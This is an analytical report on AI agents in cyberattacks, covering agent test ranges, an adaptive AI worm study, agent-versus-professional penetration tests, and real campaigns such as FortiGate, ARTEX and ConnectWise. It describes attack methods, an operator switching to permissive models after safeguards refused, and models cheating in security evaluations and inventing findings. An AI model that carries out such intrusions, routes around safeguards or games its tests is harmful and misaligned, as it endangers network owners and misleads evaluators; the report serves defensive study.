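The operator had more success working by hand. In separate attacks, they stole data from three organisations through a flaw in Citrix NetScaler, an edge device, and ran commands on 11 servers running the programming tool Marimo. They also returned to a Malaysian government body over several days, adjusting the attack each time. IT Brew reports more than 460 targets and three confirmed successes for the whole campaign, leaving out the Marimo servers. These figures combine the agent's attacks with the manual ones, so they can't be used to calculate the agent's success rate. Unit 42's Andy Piazza told IT Brew that most of the AI attacks the company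 sees "are not very successful".

The company also claims the agent did hundreds of hours of manual targeting analysis in minutes. That seems exaggerated, because a short script can check the versions of 40 servers just as quickly. The agent's more unusual contribution was deciding what to look for after the first plan failed.

### What the settings did

The three n8n servers were missing available patches, but a login requirement still blocked this exploit. The requirement protected the servers only against attacks that needed a form that didn't require a login. A company that accepts job applications through an upload form can't put that form behind a login, so it would have had to install the patch.

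The agent's failure also shows little about the servers it didn't try. Suppose 3 per cent of the 25,209 Chinese installations, or about 750 servers, had been open to this exploit. A random sample of 100 would have missed all of them about 5 per cent of the time, since 0.97^100 ≈ 0.048. Most of the addresses in the agent's sample didn't respond, so its evidence was weaker than a full sample of 100 would have provided. Unit 42 says the agent failed by a narrow margin and that servers with weaker default settings would have been susceptible.

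### What a cheap check is worth

An attacker has to decide which gaps are worth looking for. Let p be the probability that a check finds a usable gap, V the gap's value to the attacker and c the cost of the check. The check pays on average if

p × V > c, or equivalently p > c / V.

When c falls, checking for rarer gaps becomes profitable. The following figures are invented to illustrate this. Access to a small company's firewall sells for $500, an attacker has a list of 10,000 firewalls, and one in 200 has a gap that takes some reading and judgement to find. A skilled person can check a firewall for $50, and an agent can do it for $1.

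| | Person | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest probability worth checking | 10% | 0.2% |
| Cost of checking all 10,000 | $500,000 | $10,000 |
| Value of the 50 gaps | $25,000 | $25,000 |
| Result | Loss of $475,000 | Profit of $15,000 |

By the same arithmetic, defenders must block a larger share of attacks to deter an agent's operator than to deter a person working by hand. *Network Reciprocity Shapes Evolutionary Cybersecurity Dynamics* (2026) derives that attacking a defended target stops being profitable when the defender blocks a share of attacks greater than 1 − c/V, where c is now the cost of an attack and V its reward. With the costs in the table, blocking just over 90 per cent would be enough to deter the person, but the agent's operator would lose money only if the defender blocked more than 99.8 per cent. An owner can also reduce V, for example by limiting what a stolen account can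 reach.

Real figures exist for another kind of target, smart contracts, which are programs that hold and move money on a blockchain. In October 2025, Anthropic had agents examine 2,849 recently deployed contracts with no known flaws. The agents found two new flaws and wrote exploits worth $3,694 in a simulation. With GPT-5, the search cost $3,476, or $1.22 per contract, leaving a simulated profit of $218 even though only 0.07 per cent of the contracts yielded an exploit. Gizmodo reports that the cost of running such agents had fallen by 70 per cent in half a year. Another fall of that size would raise the profit on the same search to about $2,650.

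A firewall is a less convenient target than a smart contract. Many contracts' code can be read in full by anyone, and exploiting a flaw yields money directly, whereas a criminal who gets into a firewall still has to find a buyer for the access or something worth stealing. Published costs can also be too low. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), which measures what security agents cost to run, counts model use and paid lookups but leaves out computing infrastructure and the time people spend reviewing results. Paying a specialist for a few hours would have used up the $218.

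Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, expect the lower cost of finding flaws to matter most for products with few users. An exploit for a program with 10,000 users costs less to develop than one for a program with ten million, but not a thousand times less, so criminals have usually chosen the popular program. If a model does most of the development work, the small product becomes worth attacking too. A company with an unusual make of firewall therefore has less reason to expect attackers to ignore it. The agent in Unit 42's case, however, still favored widely used products. It dropped Langflow partly because there were only 84 servers, and chose n8n partly because there were hundreds of thousands.

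Carlini and colleagues also argue that a model's mistakes cost an attacker little, because if 10 per cent of attempts fail when the model reports a flaw that doesn't exist, the attacker loses only 10 per cent of the value. That holds when a false finding is easy to rule out, as with a password that either opens the device or doesn't. It is less convincing for rare gaps that a person has to confirm. In the invented example, if the agent wrongly reports a gap on 5 per cent of the sound firewalls, the attacker receives about 498 false reports along with the 50 true ones. Checking all 548 cuts the profit to about $9,500 if each check costs $10, and leaves the attacker with a loss of about $12,400 if each costs $50.

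A fixed script can try a known password on a firewall for a tiny fraction of a cent, so an agent does not make every check cheaper. The FortiBleed operators used ordinary programs for most of their work. An agent is more useful for gaps that depend on several settings at once, or for products that nobody has written a script for.

### Where agents fail

*What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?* (Deng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) sorts 200 failed runs from five agent systems by what went wrong. The models spanned several generations, from GPT-4o to GPT-5.

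| What went wrong | Share of failed runs |
|---|---|
| Missing tool or incorrect command | 26% |
| Misread output or missing knowledge | 16% |
| Forgotten findings | 18% |
| Early commitment to one route | 16% |
| Exploring without ever acting on the results | 12% |
| Completed steps not joined into a working chain | 12% |

The failures in the first two rows, 42 per cent of the total, became less common when the researchers supplied better tools and documentation. The other 58 per cent, which concern planning and tracking progress, did not.

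Agents also invent findings. *Hackers or Hallucinators?* (2026) found agents in several frameworks reporting a made-up "flag", the piece of text that proves success in a practice exercise. Even a small invention can make an attempt fail, because this work depends on exact identifiers and parameter names (*APT-Agent*, 2026). Some agents in *Staying on the Attack Path* (2026) failed to recognize a real success. They had gained control of a machine but concluded that the attempt had failed, and took a detour that roughly doubled the number of steps.

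PentestGPT requires findings to be exact extracts, which keeps invented evidence out of the record, but a model can still misread real evidence. Lovelace and colleagues ran an older version of the framework, without this rule, on the open model Kimi K2.5. In one run, the agent found a file whose name was a password but tried the decoy text inside it instead. The newer version with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 ended every valid run on the practice machines with direct proof of success. Invented findings therefore do less damage in the best 2026 systems, though much of this improvement may be due to the checking code.

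Loss of context on long tasks has diminished more clearly. In another Kimi run, the agent went back to a recording of network traffic as though it had never analysed it. *Staying on the Attack Path* describes agents that confused the machine they were working from with the one they were attacking, and searched the wrong one. By contrast, Lovelace and colleagues found no task repeated with the same objective in their runs with Opus 4.8 or its successor Opus 5. Giving Opus 4.8 an extra store of notes didn't improve the outcomes, because the agent hadn't lost anything the notes could restore. However, *MazeRunner* (2026) still lists forgetting passwords and open ports among the main reasons why the agents it tested failed.

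An agent's performance on unfamiliar equipment is harder to judge. Deng and colleagues tested web applications, practice machines and Windows networks, not routers. When they gave one agent the tool documentation it lacked, the share of web tasks it completed rose from 27 to 38 per cent, so a public manual probably helps with an unfamiliar router too. They note that newer models know common security tools much better than older ones did, but there is little reason to assume the same improvement for a rare device with no public manual. This limits the economic argument about rare products, because an agent is likely to know least about the products that human attackers have had the least reason to study.

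The failure that remains hardest to fix is that agents keep pursuing dead ends. One Kimi run spent about ten rounds guessing passwords without changing its approach. Zealot's network specialist would fixate on an "interesting" address that a human observer could see was irrelevant, and people had to intervene to break some of its loops. Deng and colleagues attribute the problem to agents' inability to estimate how many more steps a route needs. When they added such an estimate, the rate of planning and tracking failures fell from 58 to 27 per cent.

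A stronger model doesn't necessarily solve this. Lovelace and colleagues gave Opus 5 a longer practice target and ran it three times, with a limit of 60 decisions per run. It used all 60 each time without gaining a foothold. In each run, the agent created more than 50 tasks to map and test the same two exposed services, splitting the work into ever smaller questions. In two of the runs, the final record contained no exploit attempts. The agent lost no information, but it never settled on a plan. *MazeRunner* describes the opposite error, in which agents found a workable route but abandoned it too early.

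It is hard to say how much of the progress comes from the models themselves, because Lovelace and colleagues changed the model, the framework and the degree of autonomy together. Solutions to their three main practice machines are also published, so the models may have seen them in training. Their samples were small, with at most five runs in each condition.

An attacker can run a failed agent again. If each run has a 10 per cent chance of success and the runs are independent, 20 runs give an 88 per cent chance of at least one success (1 − 0.9^20 ≈ 0.88). At about $6 a run, the average for the most expensive of the three practice machines, 20 runs would cost about $120. But all three Opus 5 runs failed in much the same way, so the runs may not be independent, and repeating them may help much less.

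## Testing what agents can do on a network

Opus 5's three failed runs are too few to estimate how often it would fail at the same task. Researchers can learn more by running an agent many times on a test range, where they know the planted weaknesses and can reset the machines after each attempt. The results still depend on how they built the range, so a claim that an agent "took over a network" means little without details of the network.

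### What a result depends on

In the earlier example of 400 devices, about four had an exposed management interface, so an agent would have to examine roughly 100 devices to find each useful one. Many ranges are much smaller, and some have a planted weakness on every machine, so every machine the agent examines is a target. On those ranges, testers also can't measure how often the agent would report a weakness that isn't there, because no machine is sound.

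An agent's starting point in a test matters to anyone who runs edge devices. Testers often give the agent access to a machine inside the network, which skips the stage at which a well-configured firewall or VPN gateway might have stopped it.

Testers also choose the agent's tools, instructions and budget. They usually set the budget in tokens, the words and parts of words that a model reads and writes. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates AI models, describes six security exercises that would each take an expert more than eight hours. With a limit of 2.5 million tokens per exercise, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved five of them on every attempt. Without the limit, it also solved the sixth on every attempt. A test with a low budget can therefore underestimate what an agent could do for an attacker who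 spends more.

If nobody defends the cyber range, an agent that is easy to detect does as well as a stealthy one. On a real network, an agent that tries hundreds of passwords might lock the accounts or alert an administrator.

Testers can score an agent on whether it reaches a final goal, such as copying a database, or give partial credit for steps towards it. Partial credit helps to compare weak agents, but a half-finished attack may do little harm. Testers also have to check how the agent earned its score. In July 2026, AISI reported that models had cheated in all of its cyber capability evaluations. For example, a model might find the answer in a file the testers left behind and get full marks without attacking anything.

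### The Last Ones

AISI built a range called The Last Ones to test whether a model can carry out a whole attack, because shorter exercises test one skill at a time. The range simulates a company network, and the attack has 32 steps. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) groups the steps into nine milestones and reports that the agent has to explore the network, exploit weaknesses, steal credentials, move between machines and reverse-engineer a program. The final goal is to steal data from a protected internal database.

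In the original evaluation, the agent was a simple loop in which the model reasoned, used a tool and read the result. It had the tools in Kali Linux, a version of Linux made for security testing, and some others. AISI estimates that a person would need about 20 hours to complete the whole attack.

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, published in April 2026, reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps of the attack, which it did in three of ten runs. Each run had a budget of up to 100 million tokens. Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Mythos Preview also succeeded 73 per cent of the time on AISI's expert-level exercises, which test single skills, so its success at separate tasks was a poor guide to how often it finished a long attack.

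The average also hides a wide spread. Ten runs at an average of 22 steps make 220 steps, and the three complete runs account for 96 of them. The other seven runs therefore averaged about 18 steps:

(220 − 96) / 7 ≈ 17.7

That is only slightly above Opus 4.6's average. Much of Mythos Preview's lead came from the runs in which it got past the middle of the attack.

In May, AISI reported results for a newer checkpoint (a later saved version) of Mythos Preview. It completed The Last Ones in six of ten runs, compared with three of ten for GPT-5.5. The newer checkpoint also completed a second range, Cooling Tower, in three of ten runs. Cooling Tower includes operational technology, the computers that control physical machinery. The earlier checkpoint had become stuck in that range's ordinary office systems, so its failure was weak evidence about whether it could attack the machinery.

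In July, AISI found that two freely downloadable models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on its cyber tests as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Its September post on the newer GPT-6 Astra covers attacks outside the assigned task, so it doesn't update the May results for The Last Ones.

AISI notes that its test ranges have no active defenders and lack security tools that real networks often have, and that the model isn't penalized for setting off alerts. The testers also told the model to attack and gave it network access. AISI concludes that Mythos Preview can attack at least small, weakly defended company networks once someone has given it access, but says it can't be sure about well-defended ones.

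Other test conditions could make the results underestimate or overestimate what agents could do in real attacks. Mythos Preview was still making progress at the 100-million-token limit, so AISI expects that it would do better with a larger budget. But CyberScoop quotes AISI as saying that it normally switched off the model providers' classifiers, filters meant to block misuse, for its cyber testing. Someone using the public version of a model might have to get around those first.

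### Three successes in ten runs

A success rate of 30 per cent sounds more precise than ten runs can justify. Let p be the agent's chance of completing the range in one run, and assume that the runs are independent. The probability of exactly k successes in ten runs is

C(10, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)¹⁰⁻ᵏ,

where C(10, k) is the number of ways to choose which k runs succeed. An exact 95 per cent confidence interval leaves out values of p that would make the observed result too surprising. Its lower end is the value at which three or more successes would have a probability of only 2.5 per cent, which is about 0.07. Its upper end is the value at which three or fewer would have that probability, about 0.65. If researchers repeated the whole experiment many times, intervals calculated in this way would contain the true rate at least 95 per cent of the time.

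| Model on The Last Ones | Complete runs | 95% interval for the success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | 0–31% |
| Mythos Preview, April | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |
| Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | 6 of 10 | 26–88% |

Three successes in ten runs make it very unlikely that the agent's true completion rate is as low as 2 per cent or as high as 90 per cent, but they are consistent with a rate of 15 per cent or 50 per cent. Even no successes in ten runs is consistent with a rate of up to 31 per cent, so the fact that Opus 4.6 didn't complete a run doesn't show that it never could.

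The improvement from three to six successes is also weaker evidence than it looks that the newer checkpoint is better. If both checkpoints had the same chance of success and completed nine of their 20 runs between them, the newer one would get at least six of the nine about 18 per cent of the time by luck. It probably is better, but its success on Cooling Tower is stronger evidence of that.

More runs would narrow the interval, to about 21 to 40 per cent if 30 of 100 runs succeeded. The result would still apply only to that agent, budget and range, because runs on an undefended network cannot show how the agent would perform against people watching for it.

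Even a low success rate may be enough for an attacker who can run the agent repeatedly. But on a real network, the first failed run might lead someone to change the passwords.

### A worm that adapts to each machine

A computer worm is malware that copies itself from one machine to the next. The WannaCry worm of 2017 relied on flaws its makers had chosen in advance, so patching those flaws stopped it. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard et al., 2026) tests a worm in which a language model works out a separate attack for each machine. The worm can run an open-weight model, one that anyone can download, on the machines it compromises, so the attacker doesn't need an account that an AI company could close.

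Guan and colleagues ran the worm 15 times, for seven days each, on an isolated network of 33 virtual machines. These included Linux and Windows systems and simulated small devices, such as a printer, a camera and an industrial sensor. The model dated from 2025 and fitted on one high-end graphics processor. Every machine had at least one planted weakness and could connect to every other machine. The network had no active defences.

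On average, the worm correctly identified 31.3 weaknesses, gained full control of 23.1 of the 33 machines and started a working copy of itself on 20.4. The paper reports that the worm took control of 73.8 per cent of the network, but 23.1 of 33 is 70 per cent. The higher figure seems to come from dividing 23.1 by the 31.3 identified weaknesses.

The worm gained full control in 346 of 954 attempts, or 36 per cent. The paper's figure of 44 per cent leaves out attempts in which the agent never identified the right weakness. The worm still spread widely because other copies could try again after a failure. It could also edit its own code, so the researchers inspected each machine directly rather than relying only on the worm's records to count its successes.

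The paper doesn't say how many takeovers depended on settings and how many on software flaws. It does list each machine's weaknesses and how many times the worm took it over. Those figures add up to 337 takeovers, slightly below the 346 in the overall count. Grouped by the first way in, they look like this:

| First way in | Machines | Takeovers | Share of possible takeovers |
|---|---|---|---|
| A weak, reused or supplied login, or a service open without one | 13 | 151 | 77% |
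| A published software flaw | 10 | 106 | 71% |
| A coding flaw with no published identifier | 10 | 80 | 57% |

The last column counts at most one takeover of each machine per run and adjusts for one machine that was set up correctly in only five of the 15 runs.

About 45 per cent of the takeovers, 151 in all, began with a login or an open service, but counting all of them as configuration gaps would be generous. The researchers appear to have supplied the first login themselves in 28 of these cases. In 48, the worm also needed a published flaw to turn a limited login into full control. Excluding those 48 leaves 103 takeovers, 31 per cent of the total, that involved a login or an open service and no published flaw. Some of the machines are still hard to classify. The industrial sensor accepted commands from anyone, which could be a bad setting or a badly designed program.

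In 29 cases, the combination was reversed. The worm got in through a published flaw and then gained full control through excessive permissions on the machine. Either a patch or tighter permissions would have blocked that route.

These shares mostly reflect what the researchers planted, so they can't show what a worm would exploit in an ordinary company. They also cover all takeovers, whether or not the worm then started a copy of itself on the machine. It did so on 88 per cent of the machines it controlled, but the paper doesn't break those infections down by cause.

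Three of the machines had flaws that became public in April and May 2026, after the model was trained. Given public information about those flaws, the worm gained full control in 41 of 67 attempts. An older model may therefore be able to exploit a new flaw.

The claim that the worm can sustain itself on stolen computing power has less support. In the 15 main runs, the researchers ran the model on their own pool of 30 graphics processors. In a separate test, they gave the agent full access to machines with suitable processors, and it set up both the model and a working copy of itself in 68.8 per cent of 32 attempts. The main runs therefore didn't show the worm spreading while relying on stolen computing power. In an office without suitable processors, the copies would have to send their requests to a model running elsewhere.

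The worm was also slow. It took about five days to reach half the network because each target required hundreds of requests to the model. The researchers call their open network a worst case and recommend dividing networks into segments, so that one infected machine can reach only a few others. Firewall rules often enforce these divisions, but none of the 33 machines was a router, firewall or VPN gateway, so the study doesn't show how well such rules would have contained the worm.

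One run, which the researchers excluded from the results, shows how much damage shared administrator passwords can do. They had accidentally packaged a file of management credentials with the worm. The worm found the file, passed the credentials to its other copies and spread much faster. When the researchers shut it down by hand, they missed one copy, which used the same credentials to spread through the network again.

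### Agents and professionals on a live network

Nobody knows in advance where all the weaknesses in a working network are. For *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (2025), Lin, Jones and colleagues had agents and ten professionals test the computer science networks of a large university. The networks had about 8,000 machines, which the university scanned for flaws every month. Each professional received a student-level account and $2,000, and agreed to work for at least ten hours.

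The researchers compared existing agent frameworks with their own, ARTEMIS, which has a supervisor that assigns tasks to other agents and a separate stage that checks findings before submission. They tested two versions of ARTEMIS, one using GPT-5 throughout and the other using several models. Both ran for 16 hours, but the researchers counted only the first 10.

| Participants | Findings submitted | Valid | Share valid |
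|---|---|---|---|
| Ten professionals, added together | 71 | 69 | 97% |
| ARTEMIS with several models | 11 | 9 | 82% |
| ARTEMIS with GPT-5 | 11 | 6 | 55% |
| Three runs of older frameworks, added together | 19 | 12 | 63% |

False reports were a clear weakness of the agents. The two ARTEMIS versions submitted a total of seven, while the ten professionals submitted two. Each false report takes up the owner's time, because somebody has to investigate it before dismissing it.

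The better ARTEMIS version came second overall, ahead of nine of the ten professionals. The ranking scores each finding on severity and technical difficulty, and the published formula deducts nothing for false reports. Two professionals each had 13 valid findings, more than the nine from ARTEMIS. Lin and colleagues chose to reward difficult exploits more than ordinary penetration tests do. An owner who wants to find as many easy gaps as possible might prefer a count of valid findings.

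Both the professionals and the agents missed many vulnerabilities. Together, the professionals found 49 different ones, but none of them found more than 13. Most of them found the same two, and most of the others were each found by only one or two people. Hiring a second tester would probably have turned up many more. The agents had trouble with tasks that required a graphical interface, which could matter for network devices because many have a management page designed for use with a mouse. The older frameworks mostly reported what an ordinary scanner would find.

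The framework greatly affected the results. With ARTEMIS, GPT-5 did better than half of the professionals. With OpenAI's Codex it beat only two, and with CyAgent it did worse than all of them. Agents in two other frameworks refused the task, and an agent in another stalled early and found nothing. A poor result may therefore come from the framework and not the model.

ARTEMIS could work on several leads at once, with up to eight agents active. Some versions cost $18 an hour to run, compared with $60 for a professional. But the several-model version did much better than the GPT-5 version, so $18 an hour may not be enough to get the second-place result. Each version also had only one scored run, and a repeat could have come out quite differently.

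The study didn't test whether agents can avoid detection. The university's IT staff knew about the test and monitored the network. A researcher also watched every agent and could stop it. All the agents stayed within the permitted scope. The models date from 2025, so newer ones may well do better, though a better model wouldn't necessarily submit fewer false reports.

### Cloud settings

AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* (2026) describes a two-week test in which staff used several models to look for weaknesses in a staging copy of the institute's research platform on AWS. The copy had the same defences as the real platform but no real data. In the test's scenario, an attacker already has an ordinary researcher's access to one machine and wants to reach other people's data.

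The models found several serious problems that the staff hadn't known about. The most striking was a flaw in how the platform separated its users. An ordinary user could combine five steps to reach other users' work without those users doing anything. AISI's engineers could follow the route once they saw it, but thought a routine review would probably have missed it. One model found it for less than £150 in tokens. The whole exercise cost less than £1,000 in tokens, not counting two weeks of staff time.

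The staff tried three methods. They asked a model to review the platform's source code, let an agent explore the running system alone, and had a security researcher direct a model and approve each action. The code review was the easiest to start but took the most staff time overall. It produced the most reports of serious problems, but experienced engineers found that many were exaggerated, harmless in practice or the result of deliberate choices. The other two methods both found the five-step route. Testing a suspected gap on the running system helps show whether it is real.

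In the same test, a basic commercial alerting system flagged none of the autonomous agent's activity. A more advanced one flagged some of it, including repeated attempts to take on other identities' permissions. Owners can't assume that an alerting product will detect an agent until they have tested it.

AISI presents the exercise as a case study and doesn't report a success rate or how many runs each model had. Nobody knows how many gaps the models all missed. The results are good evidence that models can find real cloud misconfigurations at low cost, but weak evidence about how often they would.

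SecurityBuzz's *What Zealot Reveals About AI's Cloud Offensive Capabilities* suggests that cloud networks may suit agents because a program can send a structured request to do anything a person can do in a cloud console. Unit 42's Zealot worked in a cloud environment, using well-known misconfigurations and no new flaws.

### Routers and firewalls

There is much less evidence about the settings of network devices. The worm's network contained no routers, firewalls or VPN gateways, and AISI's posts on The Last Ones don't describe attacks on any. The university network must have had such devices, but the ranking doesn't separate findings on them from the rest. The tests with Batfish used router configurations, but they measured whether models that already knew the symptoms could repair the faults.

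These results don't show how often an agent would get into a misconfigured firewall. That rate matters most for gaps that depend on several settings at once, because FortiBleed showed that ordinary programs can already exploit the simplest gaps.

Researchers could test how a setting affects an agent's success fairly easily, because many manufacturers sell their routers and firewalls as virtual machines. They could build two copies of a network that differ in a single setting, such as whether the management page is open to the internet, and run the same agent 20 times on each. If the agent got in 12 times with the page open and twice with it closed, the 95 per cent confidence intervals for its success rate would be about 36 to 81 per cent and 1 to 32 per cent. These don't overlap, so even this small test would be good evidence that the setting matters. The test networks should also include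 correctly configured devices, so that researchers can count false reports, and a working log server, so that they can see which of the agent's actions a defender could have noticed.

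## Attacks in which people directed AI agents

Real attacks provide some of the evidence about firewalls that the test ranges lack. In each of the main campaigns documented since 2025, a person chose the goal and an AI model did part of the work. Some operators made most of the decisions, while others typed little more than "Go on". Each account usually comes from a single company, often one that found the attackers' own files exposed on the internet.

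### More than 600 FortiGate firewalls

Between 11 January and 18 February 2026, an attacker got into more than 600 FortiGate firewalls in over 55 countries. AWS's *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026) describes the attacker as a Russian-speaking individual or small group, probably motivated by money and with no known link to a government. The attacker had left attack plans, victims' configurations and source code unencrypted on a public server, where Amazon's researchers found them.

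The operator got in through configuration gaps. They scanned the internet for FortiGate management pages and tried commonly reused passwords on them, and the firewalls did not require a second factor. AWS did not see the operator exploit any flaw in the firewalls' software, so patching alone would not have kept the operator out.

The operator took the full configuration from each firewall, then used scripts written with AI help to decrypt and sort the passwords in it. They used stolen VPN logins to connect to the networks behind the firewalls. There they ran a program that listed the networks they could reach, scanned them for services, identified the domain controllers and ranked the likely targets. In several organisations they copied the complete database of Windows accounts. In at least one, the domain administrator's password was either the same as one in the firewall's configuration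 or weak.

The operator also targeted backup servers, which hold powerful credentials and the backups a victim would use to recover from ransomware. AWS regards this as possible preparation for ransomware but doesn't report that the operator deployed any.

A person ran this campaign using at least two commercial AI services. The operator used one to write tools and draw up attack plans with time estimates and expected success rates, and another for help when stuck inside a particular network. Once, the operator gave the second service a victim's whole internal layout, including working passwords, and asked for a step-by-step plan to reach more systems. The AI's role was assistance, because a person decided what to do with the plans, programs and commands it produced.

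The help had clear limits. The scanning program's comments only repeated its function names, and it broke on unusual input. The operator couldn't debug a failed exploit or find another approach when a plan didn't match the network. Their notes record repeated failures because services were patched, ports were closed or flaws didn't apply to the version in use. In their last note on one victim, they called its key systems "well-protected". When they met defences like these, they moved on to easier targets.

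It is harder to say how much the AI added, because nobody knows what the operator would have managed without it. AWS argues that the scale would once have required a larger and more skilled team. The number of firewalls is weak evidence for this, since 600 in 39 days is about 15 a day, and the FortiBleed operators obtained tens of thousands of working logins mostly with ordinary programs. The argument is more convincing for what came after the login, because the operator, despite modest skills, had password extractors, VPN automation and result dashboards in several programming languages.

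Some of the compromised firewalls had neighbouring addresses or used the same unusual management port. AWS takes these clusters as signs of a large organisation or a company that manages firewalls for others. If so, a single poorly configured template may account for several of the 600 firewalls.

### ARTEX

The model has a much larger role in ARTEX. According to the FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026), ARTEX is an open-source penetration testing framework that a developer known as "Autumn-27" released on GitHub in July 2026. The user states a goal in ordinary language, and a group of agents plans and carries out the steps using the language model the user has connected.

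*Agentic AI and Sustained Cyberattacks* describes how the framework tracks its work in two graphs. The first records what the target owns, such as domains and servers, and the second records each goal, step taken and weakness found. A planner agent reads the second graph and assigns a task to a worker agent, which carries it out with real tools and updates both graphs. Each update triggers the planner again until the agents reach the goal. As in PentestGPT, the findings are stored in a database outside the model.

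ARTEX's developer said the tool was for authorised tests and withdrew it on 8 October after reports of abuse. Copies and a paid version are still available. Check Point's *Inside ARTEX* (2026) counted 2,557 systems that host or once hosted ARTEX, of which 1,608 were running and open to the internet. Some of these systems presumably belong to legitimate testers rather than attackers.

The FBI's notice, issued on 13 November, dates malicious use to at least August. According to the notice, agents broke in through software flaws, as well as through weak administrator passwords, interfaces that required no login, stolen VPN configurations and leaked credentials. The notice doesn't show how often each method worked. Its examples include attacks on South Korean financial institutions that exposed the personal information of about 67,000 people. According to Tom's Hardware's *China-aligned hackers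 deploy AI agents in massive ConnectWise supply chain attack*, the security company CrowdStrike thinks the suspect in those attacks was probably based in China.

### What ten exposed consoles recorded

Ten of the ARTEX installations Check Point examined exposed their whole databases, including the operators' instructions and the agents' messages. IT-Online's *How autonomous agents are being carrying out attacks* (2026) and Spider's Web's *Program sam szuka otwartych drzwi w internecie* (2026) describe three of the campaigns.

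| Targets | Duration | What the agents collected | What the attacker could use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten services distributing unofficial iPhone apps | About two weeks | Over 300 certificates for signing apps | 3 certificates |
| 13 sites serving the trade in game accounts | About five days | Over 190,000 sets of login data | About 6,000 working logins, estimated from a sample |
| 292 cryptocurrency payment targets | Four days | 230 security findings | Nothing |

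In all three attacks, people delegated work to AI agents. In the certificate campaign, the operator mostly asked about progress and which target was closest to being breached. The agents analysed the websites, got into databases and checked whether the certificates they found would work. Check Point estimates that the models cost between $700 and $1,500, or roughly $230 to $500 per usable certificate. The agents processed about 36 billion tokens, 360 times the limit AISI set for one run of The Last Ones.

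In the game campaign, some servers kept sensitive data in ordinary files that anyone on the internet could open. One file held 21.5 megabytes of information that could be used to take over accounts. This was a very simple configuration gap. A fixed script could have downloaded the file once someone knew where it was, but the agents found it without being told where to look.

In the four-day cryptocurrency campaign, the agents produced 400,791 messages, almost 1,400 for each target, but stole nothing. They found serious vulnerabilities, but sometimes mistook a successful API response for a theft. IT-Online reports that the operator gave no further prompts after setting the goals. According to Spider's Web, however, the operator let the agents choose new victims when the first attempts brought in no money. The operator evidently didn't direct the individual steps, but may have intervened during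 the campaign.

American models appeared on three of the ten installations. Check Point saw safeguards intervene only with Anthropic's Opus 5.5, and the operator responded by switching to more permissive Chinese models, so refusal by one company's model did little to hinder this attacker.

These ten installations are less than 1 per cent of those Check Point found running, and all ten belonged to people who had not secured their own servers. More careful operators may get better results or supervise their agents more closely.

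Amazon obtained other ARTEX records by running decoys from 3 October to 5 November that imitated the services through which programs use language models. An agent has to send the model its recent findings with each request, so the agents that contacted the decoys sent Amazon records of their own campaigns. Greig (2026) reports in *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’* that the largest operation stole credentials for AI services and used them to pay for the search for more credentials.

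### ConnectWise and the 2,250 tenants

The FBI's notice also covers an attack on customers of ConnectWise, a US company that sells software to outside IT providers. According to the notice, the compromise "enabled access to more than 2,250 downstream tenants". A tenant is one organisation's separate account with Microsoft 365 and its identity system.

Microsoft's wording, published on 21 October, was weaker than the FBI's. The Vanguard USA's *Microsoft ties Storm-0940 and ARTEX AI to ConnectWise attack* (2026) quotes the company as writing that the group used ARTEX "to attempt to sign-in to more than 2,250 tenants". Microsoft added that most of the targeting failed. The FBI's phrase may mean only that a stolen credential made access possible, and nobody has shown that the intruders entered 2,250 tenants.

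The credential belonged to ConnectWise's Cloud Backup, a program that copies customers' email and files. An administrator at each customer grants the program broad permissions, and it can then sign in without a person present. Help Net Security's *ConnectWise suspends Cloud Backup service after attackers abuse its Microsoft 365 access* (2026) explains that the same credential works in every tenant that has approved the program. How the intruders stole it is unknown. A second factor on employees' accounts wouldn't have stopped them. Customers couldn't have cut the program's permissions very far, because a backup service must be able to read nearly everything and write it back.

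The best count of break-ins comes from Huntress, which monitors smaller businesses for intrusions. It confirmed unauthorised access to 162 tenants. It later found sign-in attempts from the attackers' address at nearly 1,000 tenants, with more than 300 successes. Microsoft cautions that a successful sign-in doesn't show that anyone took data. The number of successful sign-ins may be higher, because Huntress could have missed tenants it doesn't monitor.

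A round of password guessing against 327 accounts at eight organisations peaked at 2,900 attempts a minute, according to Tom's Hardware. All of the guesses, more than 151,000, failed. Several reports mistakenly apply that peak rate to the agents' separate attempts on the 2,250 tenants. The intruders succeeded with valid stolen credentials, at a slower rate of just over 200 sign-ins in a little under four minutes.

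It isn't clear how much of this needed a language model. Huntress saw the intruders move through the tenants in a fixed order, a few seconds apart, which suggests a script with a list of targets. An agent may have written or started that script. Microsoft says the agents also changed credentials and privileged roles in some tenants, which would have depended more on choosing the next step.

Microsoft attributes the attack to Storm-0940, a group it considers aligned with the Chinese state. ConnectWise agrees, but it relies partly on Microsoft's evidence, so the two attributions aren't independent. China's embassy in Washington rejected the accusation, according to *Chinese-linked hackers use AI to compromise firms globally* (Singh, 2026).

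### Operation Snowball

In November 2026, Malbear Labs, a non-profit that studies malicious software, found another attacker's working directory open on the internet. It contained more than 70 transcripts of an agent's attacks, over more than two weeks, on a European telecoms company and 13 organisations that used its data centre and cloud. Malbear hasn't named the victims.

The agent ran on the model DeepSeek Flash in a framework that the operator had customised. Writing in Chinese, the operator named a part of the network to attack and put three machines off limits. The operator otherwise supervised the agent very little, sending only short messages. Infosecurity Magazine quotes Malbear's conclusion that the operator "checked in asynchronously to review progress".

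The attack began with a software flaw in Cisco's BroadWorks, which telecoms companies use to provide phone services. The flaw let outsiders read sensitive information without logging in. Cisco had released a fix in August. The agent then gained control of two machines through flaws that became public in 2020 and 2013. A security audit of settings would not have revealed any of these three flaws, but a list of devices and their software releases should have.

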